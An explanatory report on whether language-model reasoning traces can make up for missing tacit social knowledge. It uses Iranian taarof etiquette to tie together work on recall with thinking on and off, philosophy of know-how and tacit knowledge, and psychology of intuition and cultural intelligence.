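# Can Reasoning Make Up for Missing Tacit Social Knowledge in Language Models?

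## What is tacit social knowledge, and what would it mean to replace it with reasoning?

Tacit social knowledge is what people know about how to behave among others but cannot fully put into words. It shows in how they act and in what strikes them as rude or odd in others' behavior. People learn most of it through practice. Children and newcomers pick it up by taking part, and other people's reactions correct them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, got most of their social knowledge from text instead. Many of them now write out long reasoning before they answer, which raises the question of whether that reasoning can make up for social knowledge a model never acquired.

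Taarof, the Iranian system of ritual politeness, is a useful example. At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver waves the money away and says, "Be my guest this time." A foreign rider might thank him warmly and get out. An Iranian rider would recognise the offer as a ritual and insist on paying (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025, *We Politely Insist*). This can happen even when the two agreed on the fare beforehand, according to the Middle East Institute's *what is taarof*, and shopkeepers make similar offers.

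A visitor couldn't predict this from any general rule of politeness, since by most such rules a rider who accepts a kindness with thanks has behaved well. Learning to refuse everything wouldn't work either. In one office scene by Gohari Sadr and colleagues, a boss gets up to pour coffee and offers the employee a cup, and the employee should at first decline. In another, an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, who might give offence by declining. Persian speakers learn to tell such scenes apart through years of immersion and social feedback, with little formal instruction.

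Part of taarof can be stated as a rule, such as "decline first", but knowing when the rule applies is harder. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, for which a community has no single agreed wording even though its members agree on the instances. Its example of an implicit norm is how close to stand to someone in conversation. Philosophers dispute whether the unstated part could ever be made explicit, but people plainly don't need to state it to follow it.

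### Norms and conventions

A social norm is a shared, often unwritten standard of what is appropriate in a situation, which people uphold by approving and disapproving of one another. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, analyses norms using two kinds of expectation. Someone with an empirical expectation believes that enough people in the group follow the norm. Someone with a normative expectation believes that enough people in the group think one ought to follow it, and that they may punish those who don't. On this account, a norm exists where people prefer to conform provided they hold both expectations.

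The Iranian rider expects other riders to insist on paying, and expects drivers to think that a rider should. Whether the rider likes the custom matters much less. Bicchieri predicts that when people's private opinion of a norm conflicts with what they believe others expect, they will usually follow the expectation. Both expectations are beliefs about particular people, and those beliefs can be false. A rider who lacks the norm is therefore missing two pieces of information about Iranians, and would need to get them before reasoning their way to it.

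Some norms are also conventions. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of conventions in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) says it is arguably still the received view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates it with two people who want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's, with no preference between them. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they miss each other. Meeting at either restaurant is stable, since neither person gains by going elsewhere alone, and the payoffs favour neither restaurant. Lewis called a regularity in a recurring situation of this kind a convention when, roughly, everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, wants it followed given that the others follow it, and would have wanted some rival regularity followed had the others followed that one. All of this must also be common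 knowledge in the group. Driving on the right is the standard example.

Bicchieri distinguishes conventions from norms because a convention needs only the empirical expectation. A driver, for example, keeps right because other drivers do, regardless of what they think she should do. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, since people reproach those who break them. For questions about etiquette, it is convenient to follow Lewis and treat a convention as a norm that could just as well have been different and that holds because group members expect one another to follow it.

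The more conventional a norm is, the less anyone can work out about it by reasoning. Thinking about dinner will not reveal that these two people always go to Luigi's. Taarof is less arbitrary, since refusing an offer displays modesty and gives the other person a way out. But knowing what purpose a norm serves is not enough to work out what the norm is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that norms usually do not arise in order to serve the purposes they come to serve. A society that prizes modesty could also display it in many ways besides refusing taxi fares.

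### What a model stores, and what thinking adds

A language model writes by computing how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, given the text so far, then adding one and repeating. It computes these likelihoods using billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the predictions fit an enormous body of text. If that text contained enough about taarof, the weights come to store in some form the norm that riders in Iran insist on paying, without anyone entering it as a rule. The norm is then part of the model's encoded knowledge, which is everything the weights store, whether or not a given question brings it out.

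A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, in two phrasings and from both directions (where did the band first play, and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they answered without thinking first.

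In this report, thinking means the text a model generates before its answer. A user can prompt a model to think, a technique called chain of thought, or the developer can train it to think without being asked, which makes it a reasoning model. The thinking for one question is called a trace. The weights stay fixed while the model thinks. Unless the model also has a search tool, its thinking can combine information from the weights and the prompt in new ways, but it can't bring in outside information, such as recent news from Iran.

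To find out what thinking contributes, researchers run the same model with thinking on and off. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) did this with three hybrid models, which can run in either mode. Because the weights are the same in both modes, a difference in score cannot come from a difference in stored knowledge.

The gain from turning thinking on can still come from something other than reasoning. Perhaps the model had more training with thinking on and performs better in that mode. To check, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." In one condition the sentence appeared once, and in another it repeated until the filler was as long as the original trace. Thinking was on in both conditions, and the longer filler did better, so the extra computation helped by itself. On one set of factual questions, the long filler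 raised accuracy to 26.2%, from 20.6% with thinking off. Real traces did better still, but some of the gain in a thinking on/off comparison evidently doesn't come from reasoning in the ordinary sense.

### Four things thinking can do with a social question

Suppose a model's weights hold the taxi norm, but a question in English fails to bring it out, and without thinking the model produces a gracious thank-you. With thinking on, the trace might move from the taxi to Iranian manners, then to the word "taarof", and then to insisting on the fare. Thinking would then have helped the model recall a norm it already held. Gekhman and colleagues saw much the same thing with facts. The traces rarely contained step-by-step deductions and often mentioned facts related to the answer. When the researchers gave the model a short list of those facts and switched thinking off, most of the gain from thinking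 remained. Models may well hold more of taarof than their English answers suggest, since the ones that Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested did better when the same scenes came in Persian, and the translation could not have taught them the norm.

If the weights hold nothing about taarof, the model can still compare the two possible mistakes in its trace. If the rider insists on paying when the driver meant the offer, the driver will repeat it, and little is lost. If the rider accepts when the driver did not mean it, the driver loses a fare. So the rider should insist, which is the right answer. This is derivation, which uses general principles and other knowledge to work out a norm that the weights do not encode. The same argument correctly implies that the employee should decline the boss's coffee. But it also implies that the chief executive should decline the tea, which is wrong because in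 this scene the first refusal is itself the offence. The argument depends on refusals doing little harm, but how much harm a refusal does is the part of the norm that the model was missing.

A prompt can also supply the evidence. It might describe five other rides in which the driver waved the fare away and the passenger insisted on paying. The model can then reason about what the rides have in common and apply it to a sixth. This is inference from context, and a newcomer does something similar by watching. Its inferences depend on the examples. Five riders who insist are evidence for the empirical expectation, but weaker evidence for the normative one unless the examples also include someone who doesn't insist and gets a cold look.

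Finally, the trace may contain the claim that refusing a gift is a grave insult in Iran, and the advice to accept. Or the model may have been likely to answer with a thank-you from the start, and the trace may only justify that answer. Both are rationalization, meaning a justification that sounds right but either rests on a false premise or was fitted to an answer already chosen. Rationalization can look just like derivation, and it can even end in the right answer. For example, a model might invent an Iranian law against free rides and conclude that the passenger must pay. But when Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in their traces against web searches, the traces with invented facts were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

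### The test of substitution

Only derivation would fully replace missing social knowledge with reasoning. Recall requires the model to have the knowledge already. Inference from context requires someone to supply examples, so it is at best a partial replacement, though perhaps a very useful one. Reasoning can count as a replacement even if the model doesn't reach its answers the way people do. Bicchieri describes norms as default rules that people mostly follow without reflection, but a model that needed two pages of written reasoning to arrive at the same behaviour would still have replaced the missing knowledge.

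The test of substitution is therefore this. Among cases where the model lacks the norm, does thinking raise accuracy, and does it come near the accuracy of a model that has the norm? The answer can take the form of a fraction:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy with thinking − accuracy without) ÷ (accuracy of a model that has the norm − accuracy without)

If a model scores 30% without thinking and 45% with it, and a model that has the norm scores 80%, thinking has closed 15 points of a 50-point gap, or 30%. The score for the model that has the norm has to be measured on a real model. Gohari Sadr and colleagues made this possible by training a small model, Llama 3 8B, on 345 taarof scenes and testing it on 105 others, keeping variants of the same scene on the same side of the split. Even native speakers gave the expected reply in only 81.8% of the scenes that call for taarof, so the gap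 should not be measured against perfect accuracy.

Average accuracy over all questions cannot show whether reasoning makes up for missing tacit social knowledge. For example, two hypothetical models answer the same 100 questions, 60 on norms they have learned and 40 on norms they have not, and score the same with thinking off.

| Correct answers | Both models, thinking off | Model A, thinking on | Model B, thinking on |
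|---|---|---|---|
| Norms the model holds (60) | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Norms the model lacks (40) | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| All questions (100) | 38 | 58 | 58 |

Both models gain 20 points, so a report that gave only the bottom row would make them look the same. Model A gained all of its points by recalling norms it already had, which means thinking did not replace any missing knowledge. Model B's gain comes entirely from cases where it lacked the norm.

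Calderon and colleagues split the gains this way for facts, and their result looks much more like Model A. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and only 5–20% of those that were not encoded. These figures may not hold for norms, because the taxi norm could be worked out by thinking a little about fares, whereas nobody can deduce where a band played its first show. The same method can still be used for norms, with the cases split before the gains are counted.

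Even on norms the model lacks, a higher score may mean less than it seems to. In the taarof test, 70% of the scenes call for taarof and 30% do not. If thinking only made a model more likely to refuse offers, its average could rise while it got worse at the scenes that don't call for taarof. The two kinds of scene need separate scores, because most of what a Persian speaker knows about taarof is when to use it.

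It is also hard to establish that a model lacks a norm, and one wrong answer in English is not enough. Calderon and colleagues switched thinking off when testing whether models had encoded a fact, so that they would not mistake an inference for a stored fact. They still allow that the test may have missed some encoded facts that the models got right only with thinking. Norms are harder to test because an experimenter can give the model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to a fact and see whether it supplies the missing name, but there may be no such passage for the unstated part of taarof.

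## Can practised social judgment be put into explicit reasoning at all?

Several twentieth-century philosophers argued, for different reasons, that no written passage could supply the unstated part of a practice like taarof. One reason was that the skill involved can't be adequately described in words, which would mean a model cannot write it into its reasoning trace. Another was that applying any written rule takes some skill, but a model may already have that skill.

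### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) argues against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a truth and then acting on it. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. The right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, and if it does, he may not see that it fits the position or know how to apply it.

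It's tempting to repair this by teaching him one more truth, about when each maxim applies. But he would have to apply that truth well too. The argument runs like this:

1. To act intelligently, a person must first consider a relevant rule.
2. Considering a rule and applying it are also things that people do well or badly.
3. So to do them intelligently, the person must first consider a further rule.
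4. The same holds for the further rule, and no intelligent act could ever begin.

People do act intelligently, so Ryle rejects the first step. His examples of know-how include behaving at funerals, and he thinks we follow rules of etiquette as we follow rules of grammar, without thinking of them. He calls stated rules "banisters for toddlers", meaning that they are for learners.

If a model's reasoning trace includes the rule "decline the first offer", its weights still determine whether it treats the chief executive's offer of tea as an exception. A longer trace could add a second rule about exceptions, but the weights would have to apply that rule too. Reasoning therefore always depends on a skill that isn't explicit in the trace.

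Ryle's regress shows that some know-how must come from outside the reasoning trace, but not that it has to be know-how about taarof. A lawyer who is good at applying statutes can often apply one she has never seen before, and a model might likewise have a general skill at applying stated norms. Ryle leaves room for this. He says a conscientious person who doesn't know how to behave may make up for this by reminding himself of maxims, though he may turn out to be bad at advising himself.

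Ryle also separates knowing how to behave from knowing how to advise, since good advice takes extra abilities, such as putting things in general terms. A model could therefore write an excellent guide to taarof and still respond wrongly when a taxi driver politely refuses payment.

### The reply that knowing how is knowing that

For decades most philosophers took Ryle's side. Stanley and Williamson (2001) revived the opposing view, intellectualism, in *Knowing How*. They hold that someone knows how to do something when she knows, of some way of doing it, that she could do it that way. They argue partly from grammar. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and knowing where to find a newspaper is knowing the true answer to a question.

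Intellectualists also deny that people must consider a truth before acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing. She acts on her knowledge that this opens the door, without having to think about it. If so, the regress doesn't start. Stanley later relied on automatic mechanisms of this kind to stop the regress, and *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that they can't stop it for skilled action.

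The obvious objection is that someone can know the relevant truth and still lack the skill. A swimming instructor might point to a swimmer and tell you, correctly, that you could swim that way too. You could believe her and still be unable to swim. Intellectualists usually answer that the swimmer, unlike you, knows this truth under a "practical mode of presentation", a form that can guide her movements. Some critics suspect that this answer relies on know-how under another name, and Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that the answer doesn't solve the problem.

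Evidence from brain injury also hasn't settled whether skill requires factual knowledge. The amnesiac patient HM could not form new memories of facts, yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. That looks like skill without factual knowledge. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, HM could not start the task until someone reminded him what it was, so some philosophers think his skill had a factual part too.

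Even if the intellectualists are right, it doesn't follow that a trace can contain social know-how, because many of them accept that a person can know a truth without being able to spell it out. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who acts out his moves and says, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." Without the demonstration, his words convey little about how he fights.

The philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares practical knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations that the system can already perform. The instruction "Refuse once, and refuse again if the driver repeats the offer" breaks the task down far enough for almost any model, but "Refuse unless refusing would offend" doesn't for a model that can't tell when refusing would offend.

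### Knowing more than one can tell

In *The Tacit Dimension*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, keeps her balance without being able to explain how. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, explains that she does it by steering towards the lean, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean. Knowing this rule will not keep a learner from falling off.

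Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observes that we recognise moods in people's faces but can only vaguely identify the signs we go by. Witnesses could assemble a suspect's likeness from a British police file of 550 facial features, but the likeness was still only one piece of evidence among others. Polanyi argues that we rely on such signs while attending to what they mean together. When we attend to the signs themselves, they lose their meaning. Similarly, the word "table" can seem meaningless after twenty repetitions, and a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can become unable to keep playing.

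Polanyi's bicycle example is a poor guide to what a language model could do, though. He stated the rule for balancing, but a learner can't use it because she has no time to calculate and no way to steer by numbers. A model writing about a taxi ride has neither problem. Recognising faces is a harder case because nobody can state the rule for it. Much of how a Persian speaker recognises a sincere offer may be equally hard to state, since it can depend on a pause or a look. A written description of the scene either leaves out such clues, so reasoning can't recover them, or has already put them into words.

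Polanyi thought explicit instruction had some use. In his example, a learner memorises a driving manual, then sits at the wheel and tries to follow it. Practice gradually turns the instructions into a skill, and the learner no longer has to think about the text. A model's weights stay fixed while it reasons, so it can reread the manual but can't absorb it as the driver does.

### Wittgenstein on going on in the same way

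Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is about rules themselves. He imagines a teacher training a pupil to write out the series that goes up by two. The pupil continues it correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he was carrying on in the same way. No finite set of examples rules out his understanding of the rule, and neither does an explanation in words, because he could interpret the words differently too. If following a rule always meant interpreting it, any behaviour could count as following it under some interpretation.

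Wittgenstein concluded that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". People show this grasp in what they call following or breaking the rule in actual cases, and they learn it through training and correction within a shared practice. Interpreters still disagree about whether the community's agreement makes a particular application of a rule correct or is only the background that makes rules possible.

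"Politely decline at first" leaves open, in the same way, whether one refusal is enough or three are needed, and whether the rule covers a lift from a colleague. A model could defend several answers in its reasoning trace, and the wording of the rule doesn't favour any of them. One answer is right because it matches how Iranians apply the rule. For a convention, this is the same problem as with Luigi's and Fabio's. The argument therefore counts heavily against derivation but much less against recall, because a model that has read thousands of scenes of Iranians refusing and accepting things may well apply the rule as they do.

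### Experts who leave rules behind

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of artificial intelligence, turned such ideas into an account of expertise. He and his brother Stuart described five stages of skill. A novice driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has specified, while an expert simply sees what to do. The brothers cited air force instructors who taught trainee pilots to scan their instruments in a fixed order. When researchers tracked the instructors' eyes, they found that the instructors didn't follow that order themselves.

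The Dreyfuses also had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is evidence that strong play doesn't need conscious analysis, but it comes from one player and doesn't show that analysis adds nothing. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, asked tournament players to think aloud over chess positions. For both stronger and weaker players, the moves they chose after deliberating were better than the first ones that came to mind.

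According to *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026), Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars, because driving rests on human skills that nobody could spell out as the explicit instructions a computer requires. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic. His mistake was to assume that computers need such instructions. Engineers could train networks on examples instead of writing the skill down.

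So Dreyfus could be right that expertise doesn't consist of rules but wrong about which machines could have it. Training on text may have put a good deal of practised social judgment into a language model's weights without anyone stating it. If it didn't, Dreyfus gives no reason to expect that explicit reasoning would make up for what is missing.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. He thinks it is a mistake to treat them as one thing, as the arguments so far have done.

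Relational tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason, perhaps because someone is keeping a secret or an insider doesn't realise what the outsider needs to hear. In the 1970s, Collins found a lot of it among scientists learning to build a new kind of laser, who needed contact with people who had built one. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to cycle, belongs to the body, and science could in principle spell it out. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and a person gets it by living among the members. For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable is a collective judgment. Likewise, a martial artist could win a bout by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but it wouldn't be a right move.

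Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge feel alike to the learner and usually occur together. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that relational and somatic knowledge can be made explicit in principle, but that collective knowledge can't be "as far as we can foresee". He adds that this is not a prophecy, since someone may yet find a scientific explanation of the social.

The visitor who thanks the Iranian driver and gets out lacks relational knowledge, which a friend could have given him in one sentence. Guidebooks and advice columns are full of such sentences because they tell outsiders what insiders don't bother to mention, so a model probably has a lot of this knowledge already, and reasoning may help to bring it out. The tone of voice and the hand on the chest that go with a refusal are somatic, and hardly matter to a model that only has to say what the rider should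 do. It takes collective knowledge to recognise that the tea in the meeting is a different case from the coffee in the office, or to judge a scene that no guidebook covers.

Collins has a mixed record on whether a system can have a society's collective knowledge without belonging to that society. Lowney reports that Collins said computers would never drive to destinations in traffic, because he saw this as social knowledge that no algorithm could capture. Some computers now do, so either driving takes less collective knowledge than Collins believed, or a machine can learn enough of it without being a member. Both possibilities are reasons to be cautious about predicting which tasks require membership.

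Collins has also supplied the best argument against his own restriction. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) describes people who master the language of a community without doing what its members do. He argues that a language depends on the kind of bodies its speakers have, but that an individual can learn it without having such a body. Collins had spent years talking to gravitational-wave physicists, and he later answered the same set of questions as a physicist while nine researchers in the field tried to tell which answers were whose. *Nature* reported in 2006 that seven couldn't decide and two picked Collins as the physicist. The test involved only one sociologist and a handful of short answers, but it shows that a person can learn a good deal of what a community knows through talk alone.

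Collins does not accept language models as further cases, because he learned from conversation and they learned from documents. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) look at how gravitational-wave physicists decided to ignore a paper from the fringe of their field. The physicists relied largely on tacit knowledge built up within closed groups, mostly through spoken conversation, which models can't currently access. Something similar must be true of manners, since much of the correction happens at home and goes unrecorded. But novels, film scripts and internet forums reproduce a great deal of it, far more than anyone publishes about physicists' gossip. Written evidence is likely to be scarcest for norms that are new or local, and for those that seem too obvious to mention.

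Collins and Thorne also describe "overshadowing", in which a settled body of writing dominates so strongly that a model repeats the usual answer even when a small change in the question has made it nonsense. For example, a model that has repeatedly read that Iranians first refuse what they are offered might have the chief executive refuse the tea. In principle, reasoning could help by drawing the model's attention to the changed detail, but the model could also use it to recite the familiar rule at greater length.

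### What a network can hold without stating it

All this assumes that a network can hold tacit knowledge in the first place. The philosopher Martin Davies set out conditions for this in 1990, looking for something between a rule that a system has written down and behaviour that merely happens to fit the rule. In his sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if some structure inside it causes the behaviour that the rule describes, though the rule appears nowhere in the system. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains his three conditions, which are easy to restate for taarof:

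- *Semantic description*: the inputs and outputs mean something, as a description of a taxi ride and the reply "please, I insist" both do.
- *Causal systematicity*: where several cases follow one pattern, one internal mechanism accounts for them. The same component would be at work in the taxi, at the shop counter and over the boss's coffee. A system that had memorised each scene separately would fail this condition even if all its answers were right.
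- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs of one kind share a property that sets the common mechanism going.

Davies denied that neural networks meet the last condition, because a network represents "coffee" by a slightly different pattern of activity in every context, leaving no shared property for a mechanism to respond to. Budding answers that language models represent words of similar meaning by similar lists of numbers, and that this similarity is enough for the same mechanism to process them.

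Budding's evidence comes from an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a single stored association in the language model GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave answers that fitted the new location even when the researchers reworded the question, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. This is what one would expect if a common mechanism produced all the answers about the tower. Budding admits that neither result was perfect. A later study also found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the researchers had found where the model stores the fact.

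Budding makes a reasonable case that networks can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. This is far from Polanyi's sense, though, since anyone can state where the Eiffel Tower is. To show that a model has tacit knowledge of the unstated part of taarof in Davies's sense, someone would need to find a component such that altering it changed the replies to all the scenes that call for taarof and no others. Even then, the model might be unable to describe that component in a trace, just as the cyclist can't describe how she balances.

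Leibo and colleagues go further and treat this unspoken competence as the normal case, for people as well as machines. In their theory, a person decides what to do by predictive pattern completion, in which the brain produces a likely continuation of what has happened so far, much as a language model does. They do not treat explicit reasoning as the foundation, and they reject the long tradition, strongest among followers of Kant, of deriving our political nature from our rationality. They start instead from the need to live together despite disagreements that no argument will remove.

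They illustrate the change in machines with a problem from 2016. Researchers wanted a cleaning robot to throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and expected such common-sense limits to be very hard to specify. A language model already treats the two differently, and a user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

Leibo and colleagues say they judge their model of people by its usefulness and don't claim that it shows what humans are really like, so it isn't independent evidence that manners work this way. But it suggests a useful way to think about traces. If a language model's answer continues the text before it, then thinking changes the answer by changing that text. That would explain why the word "taarof" in a trace can aid recall, and why it can't help if the model learned no relevant pattern in training.

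### When practised intuition deserves trust

None of these philosophers gives a way to tell sound practised judgment from mere habit, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, does. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of intuition. They agreed that sound intuitive judgment requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues and enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Fire commanders and experienced nurses often meet both conditions. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't, but they can feel just as sure of themselves, so confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is sound.

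Everyday manners within one's own society meet this standard fairly well. Offers of coffee, for example, are frequent and follow a pattern. The feedback is less reliable because polite people often hide their disapproval.

A language model gets an enormous amount of practice with immediate feedback during training, but the feedback is about which word comes next. That makes it an expert on how people write about social life, and this expertise should carry over to social conduct when the writing follows the conduct closely. But if people write about a custom mainly to complain about it or to explain it to tourists, the model may learn a one-sided version. Stopping to think, the usual remedy for bad intuition, would then draw on the same one-sided material.

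### When giving reasons makes judgment worse

Polanyi's pianist suggests something stronger, namely that spelling out a practised judgment can damage it. Psychologists have tested this on people.

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked far apart, from 1st to 44th. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.11 for those who gave reasons. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose the college courses that earlier students had rated highly. Wilson and Schooler argue that people often can't tell what caused a preference, so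 they list whatever is easy to put into words and then adjust the preference to fit the list.

The gap in the jam study is large, but the sample is small, and no one seems to have replicated the experiment on a large enough scale. It's also debatable whether a student who disagrees with *Consumer Reports* about jam has made a mistake.

Verbal overshadowing, in which describing a face makes it harder to recognise, has a much better record. In *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber's face while others did an unrelated task, and everyone tried to pick him out of a line-up. In the first experiment, 38% of those who had described him succeeded, against 64% of those who had not. Alogna and colleagues (2014) organised a replication across about thirty laboratories, with a plan fixed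 in advance. People who described the face right after the video were only 4 percentage points less likely to pick the robber, but the difference was 16 points when they described it after a 20-minute delay, shortly before the line-up.

So the effect is real, but smaller than it first seemed and sensitive to timing. It is less clear what the effect consists of. Describing a face may blur the memory of it, or may just make people more reluctant to pick anyone. We can't tell which is happening from line-ups that always contain the robber.

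The experiments closest to manners use "thin slices", very short samples of behaviour. Ambady and Rosenthal (1992) combined 38 results and found that judgments from clips of up to five minutes correlated with later outcomes at 0.39 on average, and that clips of under half a minute did about as well as longer ones. In *The Perils of Pondering* (2010), Ambady had people rate teachers from brief silent clips. Those who first had to think about their reasons matched the ratings of the teachers' own students less closely, while doing arithmetic in the meantime did not have this effect. Student ratings are a questionable measure of teaching, but similar ratings would be a more suitable measure of etiquette, because whether a refusal was rude does depend on what the other people present thought. However, the finding that thinking about reasons makes these judgments worse has been tested far less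 than the basic finding about thin slices.

There is also good evidence in favour of deliberate reasoning. Ma-Kellams and Lerner (2016), in *Trust Your Gut or Think Carefully?*, found that most people expect intuition to be the better way to read others' feelings. But among the executives they tested, those who tended to think systematically read feelings more accurately, both in face-to-face meetings and from photographs. In a final experiment, prompting people to think systematically improved their accuracy. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested the popular idea that people make better complex choices when distracted from them, and found no advantage for distraction in either a large experiment or a meta-analysis.

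Deliberation harms judgment mainly when people have to put into words something they took in without words, such as a taste, a face or a manner of moving. A model that reads a written taxi scene starts from words, so this explanation gives little reason to expect the same harm in models, although researchers have since looked for it there too. Wilson and Schooler's explanation applies more easily to models. If the reasons that are easiest to write down are not the ones that matter, a model could reason its way from a sound first answer to a worse one, as their students did. For example, it could reason from general courtesy that a kind offer deserves a grateful yes.

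## How far does deliberation get people in an unfamiliar culture?

The students who judged jam worse after analysing their reasons already had a practised sense of how jam should taste. Newcomers to a foreign culture have no such sense of local manners for deliberation to disrupt, so it might help them more. Psychologists have studied this question mostly in people who work or study abroad, and much of their research concerns "cultural intelligence".

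### Cultural intelligence

In a 2003 book, Christopher Earley and Soon Ang defined cultural intelligence as a person's capability to function effectively in culturally unfamiliar settings. It has four parts, illustrated here by a consultant about to spend a year in Tehran. The metacognitive part is how well she plans for encounters, notices her own assumptions and checks them against what happens. The cognitive part is what she knows about Iran and about how cultures differ. The motivational part is her interest in dealing with Iranians and her confidence that she can manage it. The behavioural part is the range of ways she can act, such as whether she can warmly refuse a cup of coffee that she would simply accept at home.

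Ang and Van Dyne (2007) turned this into a questionnaire in which people rate themselves on 20 statements. They checked it on 1,360 people, then ran three studies with 794 participants in the United States and Singapore. People who rated themselves highly on the metacognitive and cognitive parts made better decisions about intercultural situations, while those who rated themselves highly on the motivational and behavioural parts adapted more comfortably to another culture.

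A decade later, Rockstuhl and Van Dyne (2018) pooled 199 samples with 44,155 people in *A Bi-Factor Theory of the Four-Factor Model of Cultural Intelligence*. People who score high on one part of cultural intelligence tend to score high on the others, so the two researchers separated a general factor, which the four parts share, from what each part adds. The numbers below show how strongly each of these predicts an outcome when the others stay constant, with 0 meaning no link.

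| | Judging intercultural situations | Adjusting to life in the culture | Job performance, as rated by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Metacognitive | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.11 |
| Cognitive | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Motivational | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Behavioural | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.28 |

The first column is closest to what people ask of a language model, which is to judge what someone should do. Planning and checking predict this judgment slightly better than any of the other three parts. Together, the four parts explained only 2.5% more of the differences in judgment than the general factor alone. Colleagues' and supervisors' ratings of job performance depended more on behavioural range than on reflection.

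Knowledge about cultures has a negative link with job performance, driven by samples in which people reported little checking of their assumptions. The link was −0.28 in those samples and close to zero in samples that reported a lot of checking. Rockstuhl and Van Dyne suggest that people who know a great deal about a culture but don't check their assumptions may fall into sophisticated stereotyping. But this comparison is between whole samples, not individuals, and the negative sign may be a statistical artefact. The plain correlation between knowledge and performance was positive in both groups, at 0.11 where checking was low and 0.26 where it was high.

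Cultural intelligence is distinct from general ability and time spent abroad. The University of Southern Denmark's *Work related outcomes of cultural intelligence* summarises a meta-analysis of 20,642 people in which cultural intelligence predicted desirable work outcomes beyond the effects of personality, general mental ability, language proficiency and international experience.

### The trouble with asking people

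The usual objection to this research is that people rate themselves. Someone who doesn't notice when she offends people may still rate herself highly at noticing. Having supervisors rate the outcome removes some of the bias, but people still rate their own reflection.

Tests that require people to solve problems give different results from self-report questionnaires. In *Cultural Intelligence*, researchers described intercultural situations and asked participants what they would say or do, and why. Scores on these tests grouped with vocabulary scores, whereas the self-report scale grouped with openness to experience, a personality trait. PsyPost's *Problem solving tests and self reports capture different sides of cultural intelligence* describes a study of 454 students in the United States, China and Greece. The students rated themselves on 20 statements and wrote solutions to 24 hypothetical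 challenges, which raters from their own country scored. Again, the two methods seemed to measure different things. The questionnaire may partly measure how much people enjoy foreign cultures, so its link with adjustment is weak evidence that reflection helps people adjust.

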